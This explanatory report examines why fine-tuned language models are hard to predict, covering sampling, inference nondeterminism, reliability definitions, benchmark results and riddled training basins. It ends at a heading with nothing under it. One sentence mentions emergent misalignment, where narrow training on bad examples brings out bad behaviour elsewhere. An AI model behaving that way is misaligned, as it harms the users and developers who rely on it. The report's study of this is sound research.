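# Why fine-tuned language models are hard to predict, and whether perfectly reliable behaviour is possible

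## How fine-tuned language models are made, and what predicting and relying on them means

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do software agents that write code or search the web. Companies make the models in two broad steps. They first train a model on a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further, on examples or with rewards, so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines certain requests.

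The procedure a fine-tuned language model uses to produce answers forms during training; nobody writes it. Some people conclude that no such model can be perfectly reliable, while others conclude only that nobody can know whether a given model is. These conclusions need different evidence, and understanding why requires some knowledge of how training works and careful definitions of "predict" and "reliable".

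### From text to a base model

A program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens (common words, fragments of words and punctuation marks) and gives each a number. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents how six open models were made, from raw data to release. The five larger models share a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens.

Between the incoming tokens and the outgoing probabilities lies a neural network, a stack of layers in which simple arithmetic units ("neurons") combine numbers from the layer before. Each connection has a strength, its weight. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion weights. At the end of the stack every token in the vocabulary receives a score z, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

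p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every token has a nonzero probability. Software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, draws from only the more likely tokens, or takes the most likely one.

Pretraining starts from random weights. The training program feeds in a stretch of real text and looks up the probability that the network gave to the token that in fact came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability: one half costs 0.69, one in a hundred costs 4.6. Calculus then yields, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the program moves all the weights a little that way. This is gradient descent, in outline:

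θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for a step size that engineers set. The program repeats the step throughout the training text. The K2 Team used 15.1 trillion tokens for its largest model and about 22 trillion for four of the others, then added a stage of about 1.9 trillion tokens from longer, more carefully selected documents.

The network comes to represent things like grammar, arithmetic and medicine because doing so lowers the loss, although the training procedure doesn't specify any of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, describes the resulting internal features as patterns "automatically discovered in the data, rather than hand-coded ones".

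### Fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the loss and changes the text. Engineers assemble prompts with good answers, and gradient descent makes those answers more probable.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers without needing a written one to copy. Each answer is scored, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In mathematics or programming, an automatic checker can supply the score. For taste, helpfulness or safety, companies often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a second model learns to imitate their preferences, and its scores serve as the reward. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, trace this method to experiments in 2017 in which people compared the movements of simulated agents.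 The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five versions of its largest model, each for a different field, such as search or tool use. It then merged their weights into a single model and closed the remaining gaps with supervised fine-tuning.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can do any of this with fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a table W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. LoRA adds the product of two smaller tables, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so the layer multiplies its input by W + BA instead. Training changes only A and B, which together hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 per cent of the 16.8 million in W.

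Such a small correction is often enough, which suggests that most of what a fine-tuned model can do was already in the base model. Researchers call this the superficial alignment hypothesis. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made it measurable by looking for the shortest program that brings a given model up to a given score on a task. Their tasks covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, and for some of them a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance. Critics cited in the paper point out that scores on many tasks keep rising with much more training. The K2 Team also fine-tuned extensively, using 330 billion tokens in the supervised part for its largest model, though this was still only about 2 per cent of the tokens used in earlier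 training.

Even a weak form of the hypothesis matters for prediction, because a fine-tuned model keeps much that its fine-tuners neither chose nor inspected. Training a model on bad examples in one narrow area can also bring out bad behaviour well beyond that area, which is called emergent misalignment.

### What engineers choose, and what forms by itself

The K2 Team chose the number of layers, the vocabulary, the mix of web pages, code and synthetic text, the step size and the outcomes that earn a reward, but not the circuits, which are groups of connected neurons that carry out particular computations inside the trained network. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that generative AI systems "are grown more than they are built". Amodei compares this to a gardener picking the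 species, the water and the trellis, which roughly determine where the plant will grow but leave its exact shape open.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it adds 36 and 59. The model uses a method that its engineers didn't plan and that schools don't teach. One path estimates the rough size of the sum while a parallel path works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95.

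Gradient descent can produce orderly procedures that nobody designed. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes small models trained with most weights forced to zero, which makes them easier to understand. In the programming language Python, a string must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In one of these models, a circuit with two neurons and a single attention step (an operation that copies information from earlier tokens) records the opening mark, carries its type forward and predicts the matching one. The circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the network, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. OpenAI adds that these models are far smaller than leading ones and that large parts of them remain unexplained.

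Engineers also use more training to correct unwanted behaviour, because the network has no faulty line of code to fix. Long training on multi-step tasks left the smaller K2-Horizon models prone to endless repetition, so the team collected looping outputs and trained the models to prefer alternatives. In the smallest model, reinforcement learning on mathematics caused "entropy collapse", in which the probabilities concentrate on a few continuations and the answers lose their variety. The team responded by alternating mathematics with coding.

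### Four things one may try to predict

A pharmacy might fine-tune a model for its website and instruct it never to give a drug dose. Asking whether anyone can predict what the model will do means asking at least four questions.

| What one predicts | The pharmacy's question |
|---|---|
| A single output | Will the reply to this customer's message contain a dose? |
| A behaviour rate | In what share of sampled replies to such messages does a dose appear? |
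| The direction in which fine-tuning moves the rate | Will training on a thousand more refusals lower that share or raise it? |
| The result of a training run | Before any training: what will the finished model's weights, scores and rates be? |

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. Suppose a dose appears in 2 per cent of sampled replies to a message. Ten thousand samples are enough to estimate that rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. Yet the best forecast for the next reply is still "no dose", which will be wrong one time in fifty. If the software draws tokens at random, studying the model cannot improve that forecast. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard terms "aleatoric uncertainty" for randomness that no knowledge removes and "epistemic uncertainty" for uncertainty that comes from limited information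 or limited means of modelling and can be reduced. The paper recommends forecasting whether an output will be acceptable rather than its exact wording, because the wording is much harder to predict and users seldom need to know it in advance.

The direction of a change can be easier to predict than its size. Training a model to refuse questions about medication doses will very probably make it answer similar questions less often, even if nobody can predict how much less often or how the training will affect its answers about vitamins for dogs.

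How predictable a training run is depends largely on how coarse the forecast is. Nobody forecasts the individual values of 379 billion weights, but the K2 Team chose its data mix by forecasting benchmark scores at full scale. Four of its models, which differ in size by nearly a factor of ten, also followed almost the same loss curve after rescaling. The same project ran into repetition and entropy collapse, so developers can forecast averages well and still forecast particular behaviours poorly.

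### Predictable, reproducible, explainable, reliable

A process is reproducible if running it again gives the same result. The pharmacy's model may return the same text twice if the random seed, the number that determines the random draws, and everything else stay the same. But being able to reproduce the text doesn't mean anyone could have predicted it before the first run. Scrambling functions in cryptography, for example, always return the same output for a given input, but in practice the only way to learn that output is to run them.

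Explaining a model's reply afterwards is different from predicting it beforehand. A correct explanation of why a reply contained a dose may not help predict tomorrow's replies. An explanation can also be wrong even when the output is right. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but they had seen a different method inside the network.

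Reliability concerns whether outputs are acceptable, and a system can be completely predictable without being reliable at all. Zhou and colleagues imagine a program that sorts consumer complaints into five departments and always picks a wrong one. Its accuracy is zero, and anyone can predict with certainty that its next answer will be wrong.

Researchers define reliability and predictability in different ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability to include consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It measures consistency on a task with success rate p as (2p − 1)², so an agent that fails every time scores 1 and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. It uses "predictability" to mean whether the agent's stated confidence matches its record, whereas Zhou and colleagues mean whether anyone can forecast the outcome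 by any method. In this report, a model is reliable to the extent that its outputs meet a specification, a statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs.

### Perfect and statistical reliability

Two definitions follow, and they differ in their quantifiers.

- **Perfect reliability:** for every input x, and for every output y that the model can produce on x, y is acceptable for x.
- **Statistical reliability:** when x comes from a stated distribution D and y from the model, the probability that y is acceptable for x is at least 1 − ε, for a stated ε.

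Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. They add that the evidence may no longer hold when the model, the prompt or the connected tools change.

Whether a model follows the pharmacy's rule depends on the definition of failure. "Take 500 mg" breaks the rule, and "One tablet morning and night" presumably does too. It is less clear whether the model may quote the leaflet in the box or translate a sentence that the customer supplied. If a customer writes "So that's 500 mg twice a day, right?" and the model replies "Yes", it has confirmed a dose, but a filter that inspects only the output will pass the reply because it contains no number. The specification therefore has to cover pairs of input and output, and until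 someone settles the borderline cases, there is no fact about whether the model meets it.

Perfect reliability covers every input, including messages in any language or cipher, nonsense strings, and documents hundreds of thousands of tokens long. It also covers every output that the model can produce. The softmax gives each token a probability above zero, so a model that samples from the full distribution has some tiny probability of producing "Take 500 mg" after any message, although rounding inside the computer may turn the smallest values into zero. Read literally, perfect reliability is therefore impossible for such a model, however good its training. This failure comes from the sampling rule, so always taking the most likely token removes it, and trimming the list of candidates can too. Anyone who makes a claim about perfect reliability should therefore state how the software chooses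 tokens.

Statistical reliability allows for such slips, but the failure rate for a given model and rule depends on the distribution D. Suppose that 2 per cent of the pharmacy's customers ask for a dose, and that the model gives one in 0.1 per cent of those conversations and never otherwise. The failure rate is 2 in 100,000 over all customers and 1 in 1,000 over customers who ask for a dose. Over people who regularly try to make the model break the rule, it might be 1 in 5.

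A single rate also doesn't show where failures occur or how severe they are. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with six imaginary self-driving systems, each of which performs acceptably on 62.5 per cent of journeys. Some fail because of fog or winding roads, so a passenger can check the weather and stay at home. Others fail in no simple pattern. They call the more useful systems, whose failures can be anticipated, "predictably valid", as opposed to provably valid (on all inputs) or probably valid (on average). If the pharmacy's model made mistakes only in Portuguese, a human could handle the Portuguese messages. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99 times in 100 and causes a catastrophe the other time would look fine in an average. Across 15 models and 24 months of releases, they found that reliability improved only slightly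 as accuracy rose.

### The informal argument

Many people who doubt that language models can be made dependable reason roughly as follows.

1. Nobody designed the internal workings of the model.
2. So nobody can deduce its behaviour from a design, as one can in principle for a hand-written program.
3. Tests cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs.
4. Fine-tuning shifts probabilities and installs no rules.
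5. Therefore "no output can be guaranteed".

Amodei writes that researchers do not understand the mechanisms inside models, so they cannot meaningfully predict certain harmful behaviours "and therefore struggle to rule them out". Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* goes further and says that alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values, is not "a feasible safety goal".

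The companies that train language models agree that nobody designed the models' circuits, so there is no blueprint from which to deduce their behaviour. The weights completely describe the computation, and anyone who has the file can inspect them. People do not yet have a shorter description that they can reason with, but that could change. OpenAI's researchers found such a description of how a small model closes quotation marks. Large models are much further from being understood. In 2025, Anthropic's method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took researchers some hours. Amodei bet that year that this kind of diagnosis would be reliable within five to ten years.

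The premise about tests follows from the number of possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, there are about 10^54 different prompts ten tokens long, so a billion tests would cover almost none of them. Tests drawn at random from D support conclusions about untested inputs from D, within limits that depend on the number of tests. They can therefore support claims of statistical reliability, but they cannot by themselves show that a model is reliable on every input.

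"Installs no rules" is the weakest wording of the four. It is true if it means only that nobody inserts a line reading "never give a dose", but the quotation-mark circuit is evidence against the stronger reading, that training can never produce something that works like a rule. Gradient descent may well produce an exact procedure, though it provides no proof that it has done so.

The conclusion, "No output can be guaranteed", can mean either that nobody can vouch for the model (the unverifiability claim) or that every model will fail on some input (the impossibility claim). The premises support the unverifiability claim, at least for today's large models and today's methods. Spelda and Stritecky make a version of this claim when they write that developers cannot make sure of finding every vulnerability before release. The premises do not establish the impossibility claim, because they describe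 what people have designed, deduced and tested, and none of them implies that a failing input exists. All four could be true of the pharmacy's model even if it refused correctly on every message anyone could send.

The impossibility claim requires that, for every model of a certain kind, some input produces an unacceptable output. This is false if any model counts. Engineers could set a network's weights so that the end-of-text marker is always the top token. If the software always takes the top token, this model gives an empty reply to every message and never gives a dose. It is perfectly reliable but useless, so an impossibility argument must require the model to do something useful, such as answering ordinary questions about medicines, and then show that this requirement forces an error somewhere. Rice's theorem does not show this, because it concerns what algorithms can decide about programs,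 not whether those programs make errors.

We must also specify whether the argument concerns the model alone or the whole system around it. In Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues that language models alone cannot guarantee correct answers and that pairing them with symbolic tools gives more reliable results. Google's AlphaProof worked this way on olympiad mathematics. A language model proposed proofs in the formal language Lean, a checker rejected the faulty ones, and the model tried again until one passed. Any proof that passes is correct by construction, however the model arrived at it. This guarantee requires a specification that a machine can check exactly, which the pharmacy lacks because its rule depends on whether "Yes" confirms a dose.

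## Whether the same prompt gives the same answer

Two customers who send the pharmacy's chatbot the same message may get different replies. The software usually picks tokens at random, and the hardware can compute slightly different probabilities for the same prompt at different times of day. Engineers can remove both sources of variation so that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. People may still be unable to predict that answer, though, and a small change in wording may still change it.

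### Sampling and temperature

Engineers control the randomness with a setting called temperature, T. The software divides every score by T before it applies the softmax:

p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the pharmacy's model has three candidates for the first word of a reply. "Please" and "Ask" would begin a referral to the pharmacist, and "Take" would begin an instruction to take a dose.

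| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| Ask | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| Take | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

Raising the temperature T from 0.5 to 2 makes "Take" almost twelve times as likely, although the weights have not changed. How often a model shows a behaviour therefore depends on its sampling settings as well as its weights. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token instead, a method called greedy decoding.

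Random sampling can also be repeatable, because a computer generates its "random" numbers with a formula that starts from the random seed. At T = 1, the software might draw a number between 0 and 1, then choose "Please" if it is below 0.665, "Ask" if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, and "Take" if it is higher. The same seed produces the same draws, and these give the same reply if the probabilities are also the same, but on an ordinary server the probabilities often vary between runs.

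### Rounding and server load

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest after each operation. The order of additions can therefore change a sum. On a machine that keeps three significant digits:

- (1230 + 4) + 4 gives 1230, because 1234 rounds to 1230 both times.
- 1230 + (4 + 4) gives 1240, because 1238 rounds to 1240.

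Real machines keep more digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives the example of (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20, which a computer evaluates as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. The company's researchers also added eight numbers, whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

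Thinking Machines Lab showed that parallel hardware, which many engineers used to blame for the changing order, is mostly not the cause in language models. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models, has many cores working at once, and if each core added its result as soon as it finished, the order would vary from run to run. But the lab's researchers point out that the programs that compute a model's next token typically avoid sums that depend on which core finishes first. They also repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results each time.

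The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. A server processes requests in batches to save time. In a large batch, each core can do all of one request's additions for a given sum. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines their partial results. In the three-digit example, one core working from left to right gets 1230. If a second core adds 4 + 4 while the first holds 1230, the combined result is 1240. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but customers can't control what others send.

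Most of these differences affect only the last digits of a score and don't change the reply. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that they matter when two candidate tokens are almost tied. A tiny change can then put the other token first, and the rest of the text may diverge because each new token depends on the earlier ones. A fixed seed doesn't prevent this. In the example at T = 1, a draw very close to 0.665 could select "Please" under one load and "Ask" under another. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that numerical differences can change sampled text in this way whenever the temperature is above zero.

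Anyone who claims that a greedy model is perfectly reliable must therefore consider server load, which can affect rounding in the model's calculations. A pharmacy might test a message at night, when the server is quiet, and see the model refuse to give a dose. On a busy afternoon, the same message could in principle produce a different reply. That reply would not necessarily contain a dose, but the night-time test does not rule it out.

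### Making the answers repeat

Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 distinct versions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

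Both continuations are true, so the number of distinct replies is a poor measure of accuracy. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Detent*. When they changed only the load on a server running SGLang, its answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5 per cent.

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the relevant kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU, so that each one always adds a request's numbers in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. For example, the attention step may need to combine information from 1,000 earlier tokens. To use four cores, ordinary software splits this work into four parts of 250, and under a different load it might use a different number of parts. The new kernel always splits it into three parts of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. With these "batch-invariant"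 kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

The fix made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, still about 60 per cent longer than with the standard software.

Engineers have since reduced the slowdown considerably. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results often vary because the serving software chooses between kernels according to batch size. Their system fixes those choices in advance. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes in SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which documents a Chinese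 open-weight model, reports using batch-invariant and deterministic kernels throughout training and use "with minimal performance overhead".

Other teams leave the kernels unchanged. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the size and layout of the batch constant. It also describes a rival system, LLM-42, which generates text the fast way, checks it against a reference version, and rolls back when the two differ.

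Developers want repeatable outputs partly because reinforcement learning works better with them. The training program has to recompute the probabilities of tokens the model has already sampled, and rounding can make the recomputed probabilities differ from the originals. Xin and colleagues report a training run that collapsed under standard software but stayed stable once the probabilities matched exactly.

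Answers are repeatable only on a fixed setup. Thinking Machines Lab warns that a different GPU or software version may produce different results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that responses differed significantly when the number or version of GPUs changed, especially in models that write out long chains of reasoning. In those models, an early rounding difference can alter everything that follows. A pharmacy that rents its model over the internet therefore depends on the provider to use batch-invariant software and keep the whole setup unchanged.

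### Deterministic but still unpredictable

Even if the provider does all this, so that each prompt has exactly one reply, the pharmacy may have no way to learn that reply except by sending the prompt, as with a scrambling function in cryptography. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) separates several reasons why people can fail to predict a deterministic process. Weather forecasts go wrong because small measurement errors grow over time. That problem does not arise here, because a prompt is a finite list of tokens and anyone who has it knows the starting conditions exactly. But there may be no way to calculate the reply faster than the model does.

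The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. His standard examples are cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells where a fixed rule computes each new row from the one before. One simple automaton starts with a single black cell and adds another on each side at every step. Its nth row has 2n − 1 black cells, so anyone can describe the millionth row without computing the earlier ones. Under Rule 30, each cell's new colour depends on its own previous colour and those of its two neighbours. It turns black if only the left neighbour of the three was black, or if the left neighbour was white and at least one of the other two was black. The pattern looks disordered, and Wolfram conjectured that for most such systems the only way to find a distant row is to compute every row before it.

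*Free agency and determinism* (2021) observes that Wolfram illustrated the idea without defining it exactly. Zwirn and Delahaye defined a process as irreducible if any program that computes its nth state for every n must also produce, along the way, data from which a second program can recover each earlier state with little computation. They then proved that no program can be faster than an efficient step-by-step simulation of such a process by more than a constant factor. The definition requires the program to work for every n because the fastest program for any single state just prints the stored answer. Zwirn and Delahaye left open the problem of proving that any particular system, even Rule 30, meets their definition.

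The evidence for language models is even more indirect. Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning*, describes machine learning as "fundamentally connected to the phenomenon of computational irreducibility", but that connection doesn't prove there is no shortcut to predicting what a trained model will do.

Two mathematical results together make it implausible that any method could forecast every output of a language model far faster than running the model, and they are the nearest thing to a proof of this. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, showed that a language model can carry out any algorithm if software keeps feeding its output back to it. They used a simple system of 1,857 text-replacement rules that is known to be able to imitate any computer. An automated search found a prompt with which an open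 Llama 4 model, at temperature zero, applied every rule correctly. Zwirn and Delahaye derive a theorem that if a machine can imitate every other machine, no one can speed it up by more than a small factor across all its computations.

The proof by Lewandowski and colleagues concerns the worst case. It needs a specially constructed prompt and a memory that can grow without limit, whereas a commercial model reads a limited amount of text at a time. It does not show that answering a customer's question about cough syrup requires an irreducible computation. Shortcuts clearly exist for ordinary text. Many servers save time by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. This saves time only because the small model often correctly predicts what the large one would have written.

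Predictability also depends on the level of detail. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work suggesting that irreducibility depends on how one represents a problem. The exact wording of a reply might therefore be irreducible even if it is easy to predict which language the reply will be in or whether it will be a refusal.

So computational irreducibility remains an assumption about language models in ordinary use. Even if it holds, it would be a limited obstacle, because it concerns how much computation a forecast takes. The pharmacy could run a deterministic model on a message and inspect the reply before deciding whether to show it to the customer, but it could not run the model in advance on every message that anyone might send.

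### Changes in wording

Customers seldom send identical messages. One asks "How much ibuprofen can a six-year-old have?" and another writes "my son is 6, how much ibuprofen". A pharmacist would treat these as the same question, but the model receives different lists of tokens, so its calculations differ from the first layer onwards. Batch-invariant software guarantees that each wording gets the same reply every time, but not that the two replies agree.

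Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested whether leading models answer easy questions correctly every time, including when the question changes slightly. The Google researchers began with failures that people had posted on social media and sorted the skills involved into 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule. They then wrote new questions, keeping only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. Each question also had to be easy to explain, solvable with common sense, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. For example, models had to say how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them, or give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

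The final test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family contains an original question and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Models answered without web search or code. To pass a family, a model must answer each of the four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

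The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of prompts correctly on a single attempt. They scored 100 per cent when one correct answer in a family was enough, but averaged 85.8 per cent, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4, when every answer in the family had to be right. The weakest model scored 18.6 per cent.

Part of this fall is expected, because 16 correct answers are harder to get than one. Its size also indicates how the errors are distributed. Faisal reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was 97.8 per cent correct on a single attempt. If its errors were scattered independently over all the prompts, it would pass only about 70 per cent of families (0.978^16). It passed 92.4 per cent, so its errors must be concentrated in relatively few families, which makes them easier to anticipate.

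Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 per cent of wrong answers to visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did on text. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 31 per cent of wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23 per cent from miscounting objects. Pictures accompany 316 of the 544 prompts. A pharmacy whose customers only type should therefore expect fewer failures of this sort than the overall score suggests.

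The researchers deliberately chose questions that some model had already got wrong, so the scores do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. People made mistakes on the questions too; Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt. A model can fail a family of questions either by changing its answer to the same prompt or by getting a variant wrong, so the 85.8 per cent figure does not isolate the effect of wording. It does show that one correct answer is weak evidence that a model will answer the next version of the question correctly.

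### Whether numerical noise makes a model indeterminate

Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues argue in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* that a model's behaviour is intrinsically indeterminate. In their account, rounding and the arbitrary order of parallel operations create low-level noise, which the chaotic dynamics of deep networks amplify into different replies. They compare the unrepeatability of each conversation to the mortality of living things, and suggest that this indeterminacy may help explain why language models are so capable. If they are right, even complete knowledge of the weights and the prompt would not be enough to predict a greedy model's reply.

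The experiments on reproducible inference are strong evidence against this. Complete knowledge would include the other requests in the batch, which the server's operator could record and replay. The variation that customers see is therefore mostly epistemic uncertainty, which more information can reduce. Batch-invariant kernels remove the dependence on other requests altogether. Karelin and colleagues had already argued that complete determinism may be impractical for the largest models, because deterministic algorithms are slower and such models run on thousands of devices. Engineers reported small slowdowns in 2026, which weakens that argument, although rare hardware faults remain possible, as in any computer.

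Karelin and colleagues also propose that randomness has no constructive role if engineers can remove it without affecting the system's behaviour. Their own example seems to fail this test. With batch-invariant kernels, the Qwen model still wrote about Feynman, but its answer was the same every time. In the reinforcement learning experiment by Xin and colleagues, only the exactly matched run stayed stable. Randomness in sampling may well be useful, for instance to produce varied answers for reinforcement learning to compare, but engineers add it deliberately and can reproduce it from a seed.

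Removing the rounding noise does not make a network less sensitive to small differences. If a change in the last digit of a score can lead to a different reply, it still can after engineers remove the noise, and customers will still introduce small differences in their prompts, such as a typing error or an extra comma.

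## Whether the same fine-tuning gives the same model

Suppose the pharmacy orders the same fine-tuning job twice, with the same starting model, thousand refusals and settings. The two models may score equally on a test and still answer some customers differently. Fine-tuning uses random numbers in several places, and the random seed fixes them. The seed sets the order in which the training program reads the examples. In LoRA, it usually also sets the starting values of the small table A, while B starts at zero.

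A second fine-tuning run repeats the first bit for bit if engineers use the same seed, the same machine and deterministic software. Changing the seed, deleting one example or altering the last digit of one weight changes the gradient steps, and the two runs may then produce very different models.

Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, offer an explanation of how tiny changes can have large effects. They cite earlier experiments in which changing one weight by a single bit made trained networks vary about as much as several sources of randomness combined did. Ly and Gong, of the University of Sydney's School of Physics, posted their paper as a preprint in October 2025. Pace (2026), in *L'Intelligenza artificiale è imprevedibile per una ragione matematica*, reported in November 2026 that Nature Machine Intelligence had published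 it.

### Riddled basins

Ly and Gong treat training as a dynamical system, which is a rule that moves a point step by step. Here the point is the model's full list of weights, and the rule is gradient descent with the training examples in a fixed order. An attractor is a set of points that training approaches and then stays in. Its basin of attraction is all the starting points from which training ends there.

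Rain on a mountain range works in a similar way. Each river collects the water from one basin, and a drop that lands a metre from the ridge reaches the same river even if the wind moves it by a centimetre. Such a small shift can change the river only for drops that land almost exactly on the ridge. The ridge may be a fractal, with new detail at every magnification, but as long as it has no area, we can predict which river almost any drop will reach by measuring its landing place accurately enough.

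A basin is riddled if, for every starting point θ in it and every distance δ greater than zero, the points within δ of θ that lead elsewhere fill a volume greater than zero. Each exact starting point still has a single destination, but anyone who knows the starting point only to a finite number of digits cannot rule out other destinations, however many digits they have.

### A network with four weights

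To find out whether training can produce riddled basins, Ly and Gong studied a network with two neurons, each with one incoming weight w and one outgoing weight v:

f(x) = ½ [v₁ tanh(√2 w₁x) + v₂ tanh(√2 w₂x)]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The training data were eight pairs of numbers chosen at random, but every step used all eight, so the training itself involved no randomness.

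Swapping the two neurons leaves f unchanged, so if they start with identical weights, they receive identical updates. The settings with identical neurons form a plane in the four-dimensional space of weights, and a run that starts in this plane never leaves it. The settings in which one neuron's weights are the negative of the other's form a second plane. Most runs from random starting weights approach one of these two planes, though with a large step size η the weights can grow without limit.

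At η = 2.7, the network meets the conditions that earlier mathematical work had shown to be sufficient for riddling:

- The first plane contains a chaotic attractor. Two runs that start close together inside the plane move apart by about 13 per cent per step on average.
- Runs that start slightly outside the plane move towards it on average, by about 2 per cent per step in the slowest direction.
- The attractor contains rare points where small distances from the plane grow instead. Ly and Gong inferred this from short stretches of training. The distance grew in 28.9 per cent of stretches of 32 steps, and in 0.7 per cent of stretches of 512 steps.
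- Runs that leave the neighbourhood of the plane have somewhere else to go, either the second plane or infinity.

A run that comes near the first plane moves chaotically beside it and may pass close to one of the rare unstable points, where it can be thrown away from the plane and end at another destination. Because the motion is chaotic, arbitrarily close to every starting point in the basin there are starting weights from which a run is thrown out this way. Algebra shows that a run on one of the planes cannot leave it, but the evidence for the other conditions comes largely from simulation.

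Ly and Gong then measured how much a more accurate starting point helps. They let f(ε) stand for the probability that two runs end at different destinations when their starting weights differ by at most ε. For small ε it follows a power law:

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

The number φ is the uncertainty exponent. If φ is 1, halving ε halves the share of uncertain outcomes. If φ is 0, extra accuracy doesn't help at all. From 10,000 pairs of runs at each value of ε, Ly and Gong obtained φ = 0.080. Halving the share of uncertain outcomes therefore requires

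ε_new = ε_old × (½)^(1/0.080) ≈ ε_old / 5,800

This is almost four orders of magnitude. Reducing the share from 40 per cent to 5 per cent takes three halvings, so the starting weights would have to be nearly 200 billion times more accurate. Ordinary 32-bit numbers have about seven significant digits, which is enough for fewer than two halvings.

The result depends on the step size η. The same network showed no riddling at η = 0.1 and a mixture of riddled and ordinary regions at η = 1.

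### Larger networks

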